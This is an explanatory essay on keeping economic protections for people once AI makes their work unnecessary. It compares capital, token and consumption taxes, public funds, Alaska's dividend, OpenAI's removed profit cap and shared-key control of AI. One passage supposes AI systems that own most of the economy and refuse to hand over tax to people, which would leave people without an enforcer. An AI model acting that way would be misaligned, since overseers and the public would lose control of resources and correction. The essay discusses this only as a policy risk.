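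Free access might be better evidence, since free users pay nothing, but many of them could become customers. Suppose a free user costs $2 a year to serve, and one in 20 later takes out a subscription that brings the company $100 in profit. Free users then bring in an average of $5 each. If most people lost their wages and only one in 100 could afford to subscribe, that average would fall to $1, and a selfish company would end the free service even if the cost of answering questions hadn't risen. People who had already copied open-weight models would still have them, but new ones would appear only while somebody had a reason to give them away.

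The losses so far are weak evidence too. American workers still receive about half of all income because employers still need them, so their present share can't show what they would get if employers no longer needed them. The missing office workers are closer to that situation, but most of them can still look for work in parts of the economy that are hiring.

We would learn more from how companies behave when serving people who will never pay means turning away people who would. This would happen in a chip shortage, for example, because every free answer would take computing power from a paying customer.

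## Can protection be made to last without relying on goodwill?

Companies and governments that treat people well because they need them could promise to keep doing so once they no longer need them, but by then they would gain by breaking the promise. Suppose Anna needs Clara's help to build the machine that will replace Clara, and offers her a sack of grain every winter for life in return. Once the machine works, Anna saves a sack a year by stopping. Clara can foresee this, so she has no reason to help unless something other than Anna's wishes will hold Anna to the bargain. Economists call this a commitment problem. The same problem explains why the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of revolt held out for the vote when the elite offered them a single payment.

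We can therefore ask of any proposal to protect outsiders who could undo it and what would stop them. A protection is more likely to last if several separate parties must agree to undo it. Suppose a legislature has a 10 per cent chance each year of wanting to cancel a payment. If it can act alone, the payment has about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. If a court must also agree, and has its own 10 per cent chance each year of doing so, that rises to 74 per cent. Adding a third such body raises it to 97 per cent. These figures assume that the bodies decide independently. If one party or company controls all three, they protect people no better than one would.

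### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines do all the work, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They think voters would accept it more easily than today's taxes. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, and full automation would remove that reason. Most people also think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages.

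Owners could respond by moving their capital abroad. They can't ship a finished factory, but they can build the next one in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One of them raises its tax, and from then on she reinvests all her income in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, she would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. At 100 per cent a year, which self-building robots might earn, it would take about seven months.

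A tax haven today stays fairly small because its output depends on its workers, so larger countries can punish it easily. Trammell and Patel warn that a haven full of robots could outgrow all the countries trying to punish it, and might threaten them militarily. They therefore think the tax would need a worldwide agreement, but they are not confident that countries would reach one.

Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers. Suppose machines cost 1 each and yearly output is the square root of their number, so 100 machines produce 10. Workers and owners split this equally, receiving 5 each. Owners therefore earn a 5 per cent return, and they won't invest for less. A 20 per cent tax on that return leaves them with 4 per cent, so they stop replacing machines until the remaining ones earn 6.25 per cent before tax, which happens when 64 are left. Output is then 8, workers earn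 4 and the tax raises 0.8. Even if workers received all of the tax, they would have 4.8 instead of 5. International agreement doesn't help, because owners can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

This is a strong objection while most people still earn wages. But someone whose work is worth nothing has no wage to lose, and even a small part of the 0.8 would leave her better off. Outsiders with and without jobs could therefore want opposite policies, which would make it harder for them to defend any tax together.

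Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid both problems, since owners can't move land abroad or produce less of it. Trammell and Patel reply that these taxes would raise too little to limit inequality, because natural resources receive only 5 per cent of the world's income. The revenue might still be enough to keep everyone alive. A tax that took all of this income would raise about $750 per person today. If the world economy grew 20-fold while prices and the share going to resources stayed the same, it would raise $15,000 per person.

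None of these taxes gives a government a reason to keep collecting it for the benefit of people it no longer needs, and a legislature can usually repeal a tax as easily as it passed it. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier "as long as democracy lasts", but preserving democracy is most of the difficulty.

### Taxes for different stages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose changing the main tax as the economy changes. In their first stage, when people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming, governments would rely mainly on taxing what people buy. Owners would pay the same rate whether they spent their money now or later, so the tax would not discourage them from investing.

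However, an owner who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax until she spends it, and her wealth and power can keep growing in the meantime. Trammell and Patel note that a flat consumption tax would still let a few people end up owning all the capital.

In theory, an unexpected one-off tax on existing capital would be better than taxing its returns every year, because it can't deter investment that has already been made. But a government that did this once might do it again, and if investors expected that, they would build less. Korinek and Lockwood consider the tax impractical for this reason. The owners would need the government to bind itself too.

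In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, so a tax on human spending misses much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital. They compare this to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. If the AI systems' capital grew from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year, a 4 per cent tax would take 48 and leave 1,152. The capital would still grow by about 15 per cent a year, and so would the tax revenue. If people cared more about spreading consumption evenly over time, the best rate would be about 11 per cent.

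Korinek and Lockwood calculate how much people should take, but they don't explain why AI systems that owned most of the economy would hand it over. If the AI systems refused, they would keep 48 in the first year and far more later. The tax therefore needs an enforcer stronger than the AI systems paying it, and people may not have one by then.

### A tax on AI use, passed early

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, suggest a tax that governments could prepare now. AI models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. Under a 10 per cent token tax, a company that billed a user $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply where the customer was, so countries without their own AI companies would also collect some money. It would exempt AI that businesses buy to make other things,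 which a general sales tax would have to cover.

To stop AI companies from reporting too few tokens, the cloud companies that run their models would check the counts. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model, or send auditors to inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. A firm that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would avoid the tax unless governments could track the chips.

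They argue that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. To avoid discouraging innovation, they also suggest phasing it in only once AI profits become enormous. A government could do both by passing a law now that takes effect when profits reach a certain level. But AI companies would then have years to lobby for its repeal before the public received any benefit worth defending. A small tax that paid people something from the first year might be harder to remove.

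Foreign governments could also undo protection. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, since most of the companies affected were American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries acting together, such as those in the European Union, could resist this pressure better than one country could.

### Owning part of the machines

Governments could also give people ownership instead of taxing owners. A public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay out some of the profits, as Norway does with its oil money. Universal basic capital would give each person shares of their own. Korinek and Lockwood describe both as a kind of insurance. If AI progress stalls, the shares earn little, but people still have wages. If AI takes over most work, the shares should earn more just as wages and the taxes on them disappear.

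Governments have mostly only studied these ideas. On 21 May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to look into universal basic capital, along with severance pay and employee ownership (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, 2026). The order doesn't set up a fund or give anyone shares.

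In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan in Congress. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that large AI companies would make a one-time transfer of half their stock, creating a fund worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent a year would give each American a little over $1,000 annually. A seven-member commission could use the fund's votes to block company decisions that would harm the country. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.

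Congress could abolish such a fund by passing another law. The commission would be even easier to change, because the president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them. A president who was friendly with the AI companies could choose people who would never vote against those companies.

Ownership would also change what the public wanted. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that ownership would give the government an incentive to make sure these companies never failed. Citizens would have a similar incentive. If a safety rule cut the companies' profits by 10 per cent, and payments to citizens fell by the same proportion, each person would lose about $100 a year. Some people who would otherwise support the rule might then oppose it.

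Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, because a government would have to confiscate property from millions of owners. But a person with no wage and $20,000 in shares might have to sell them to pay the rent. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how fast people can spend such assets. Somebody would then have to hold the shares and enforce the limit, which would give them some power over the owners.

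People who lose their jobs to AI may also find it hard to demand any of this. Another article in The New Republic argues that they should own the machines that replaced them but are too scattered to organise. Steelworkers shared a workplace and an identity, but a profession that stops hiring beginners shrinks before its members see themselves as a group. A regular payment to everyone might give people a common interest that their work no longer provides.

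### How Alaskans defended their dividend, and lost half of it

Alaska has tested this idea for more than 40 years. In 1976 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Politicians may spend the fund's earnings, but not the money paid into it. In 1982 the state started sending nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly payment from the earnings. Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, wanted each Alaskan to have a personal reason to stop politicians from wasting the fund.

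This worked well at first. When low oil prices caused a state budget deficit in 1999, politicians asked voters whether the government could use some of the fund's earnings. More than 80 per cent voted no, and the payments continued in full.

In 2016, after oil prices fell again, another governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend without asking the voters. Each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Opponents sued, arguing that state law required the full amount. The constitution protected the fund itself, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the payment each year and that the governor could veto it.

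Alaskans could still vote, and after Walker dropped out of the next election they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full dividends. In most years the legislature still paid less than the old formula required, because it had come to rely on the fund's earnings for schools and other services. The 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as in 1982, but after inflation it was worth about 30 per cent as much.

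This is partly because Alaska has no state income tax. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 costs a rich resident and a poor one the same amount, while an income tax would cost the rich one much more. Well-off Alaskans therefore had a reason to prefer the cut, although they received the dividend too.

The recipients in Alaska were voters whom the state still needed, yet they lost a large part of their payment in a single budget. Politicians did not steal the money, and many residents wanted the services it paid for. A constitutional rule for the payment itself would have been harder to break. People outside the state never received anything, and a national AI fund would likewise leave out most of the world.

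### OpenAI's broken cap

AI companies can also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, without waiting for a law. Korinek and Lockwood describe such promises, called windfall clauses. Suppose a company promises to give away half of any yearly profit above 1 per cent of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion today. Making this promise costs almost nothing, because no company has ever earned that much. If the company later earned $5 trillion in a year, it would owe $1.9 trillion and have a very strong reason to find a way to avoid paying.

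OpenAI's cap on investors' returns is the best-known promise of this kind. When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and said it expected lower limits for later investors. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

OpenAI's profit cap was less strict than it sounded. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and Altman said in 2021 that new caps were single-digit multiples. In 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would rise to about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

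OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after opposition from former employees, legal scholars and others, but hinted that it might remove the cap, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports. The Japanese investor SoftBank had promised OpenAI $30 billion but could have reduced this to $20 billion if the restructuring had not gone ahead. OpenAI therefore had $10 billion at stake while it was competing with other companies for money and chips.

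The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares instead. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders now gain in proportion to their holdings, and that the foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. To see the difference, suppose the investors' caps had totaled $1 trillion.

| Total value for owners | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
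|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The extra shares could narrow the gap in the last row. But in this example the foundation still gains if OpenAI does moderately well and loses a lot if AI transforms the economy, which is when outsiders would most need the money.

Outside officials had some influence. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, writes that OpenAI talked for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, and changed its plans as a result. In the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (California Department of Justice, 2025), OpenAI accepted the state's conditions for not objecting to the plans. The nonprofit kept control, but investors' returns are no longer capped.

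The foundation can appoint and replace every director of the company. But when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so dismissing that board would mostly have meant dismissing themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year a second foundation director would not sit on the company's board.

### Spreading control over AI

Taxes, funds and promises all depend on someone powerful continuing to pay. Another approach is to prevent anyone from becoming powerful enough to stop paying. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers competition policy a critical tool for this. He worries that a few companies could control much of the world's thinking labour and punish a country by withholding it, much as a national strike would. Competition authorities could make this harder by blocking mergers or splitting up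 companies.

But these authorities are part of the government. Carvalho expects governments that are racing one another to relax the rules for their own AI companies and then bring the companies into national security work. A government that sees a giant AI company as a military asset has little reason to break it up. Competition policy would also not feed people who have no money. It might still preserve several powerful companies, each with a reason to stop the others from seizing property.

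Releasing a model's weights is hard to undo, since nobody can recall the copies. But a family with one computer could run the same model as a company with a million chips and still be unable to compete with that company.

*The benevolence of the butcher* argues that company shares alone would probably not protect people, and proposes sharing control over the AI itself. Each citizen might hold a piece of a cryptographic key, and the AI would obey an order only if enough citizens supplied their pieces.

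Cryptographers have known how to divide a key like this since 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. We draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give Anna the point (1, 10), Boris (2, 13) and Clara (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With more complicated curves, recovering the key can take three people or even three million.

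If a million people hold pieces and an order needs 600,000 of them, any 400,001 holders can block it by refusing. Raising the requirement would make the AI harder to misuse, but would let a smaller group bring the country to a halt. The essay acknowledges this problem but has no solution to it.

People might also sell their pieces. In a country of 340 million, one piece would hardly ever decide anything, so a poor person might reasonably accept $1,000 for it. Buying 60 per cent of the pieces at that price would cost about $204 billion, which a few very rich owners could afford. A law could ban such sales, but somebody would have to enforce it. Owners could also train another AI without a lock, unless whoever controlled the chips stopped them. The scheme would have to start before anyone had an unlocked system, and its author thinks it could probably work only within one country.

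### When spreading power makes things worse

Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are useless for production might still have influence if they could do serious damage. A disgruntled worker might threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him. They hope people could have enough of this power to demand a say but not enough to ruin everything. No one has shown how to give people that much power and no more. If AI let each of the world's 8.2 billion people build a biological weapon, and only one in 100 million wanted to use it, there would be 82 attackers.

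Spreading power helps when harm requires many people to agree, and hurts when anyone can cause it alone. A shared key helps because a would-be dictator has to persuade hundreds of thousands of others. Open models and large numbers of AI companies mostly hurt, because they give more people the means to cause harm alone. If each company independently has a 2 per cent chance a year of letting somebody misuse its AI disastrously, the chance of at least one such disaster in a year is about 10 per cent with five companies and about 64 per cent with fifty.

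Having more companies would also increase competition, making it more expensive for each one to pause for safety or keep staff it didn't need. A country that required citizens' approval for every important use of AI would face similar pressure from foreign rivals. It might drop the requirement in an emergency and never restore it.

The table compares the proposals by who could end them and which motives would have to prevent that.

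| Proposal | Who could undo it | Motive it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on capital, spending or tokens | Legislatures, foreign governments, and owners who move or refuse to pay | Politicians' wish to win elections |
| Public fund with a dividend | Legislatures and governors | Recipients' self-interest, backed by votes |
| Shares in people's own names | Legislatures, or people who sell | Richer shareholders' fear for their own property |
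| Windfall promise | The company's board and investors | Directors' goodwill, or officials' determination to enforce it |
| Competition policy | Governments | Politicians' fear of powerful companies |
| Open models | Nobody, for copies already made | Developers' interest in releasing new ones |
| Shared key | Anyone who buys enough pieces or builds an unlocked AI | Holders' wish to keep their say, and chip owners' fear of a rival with an unlocked AI |

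Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems property rights. This would add another group with a reason to defend the law, but that group could also rewrite it.

A government could combine several of these measures, but some work against each other. Open models make token taxes harder to collect, because people can run the models privately. Competition policy could reduce the income of a public fund that owned AI shares. If rivalry halved the companies' profits, a dividend of $1,000 would eventually fall to about $500, which would give the government a reason to protect the companies from competitors.
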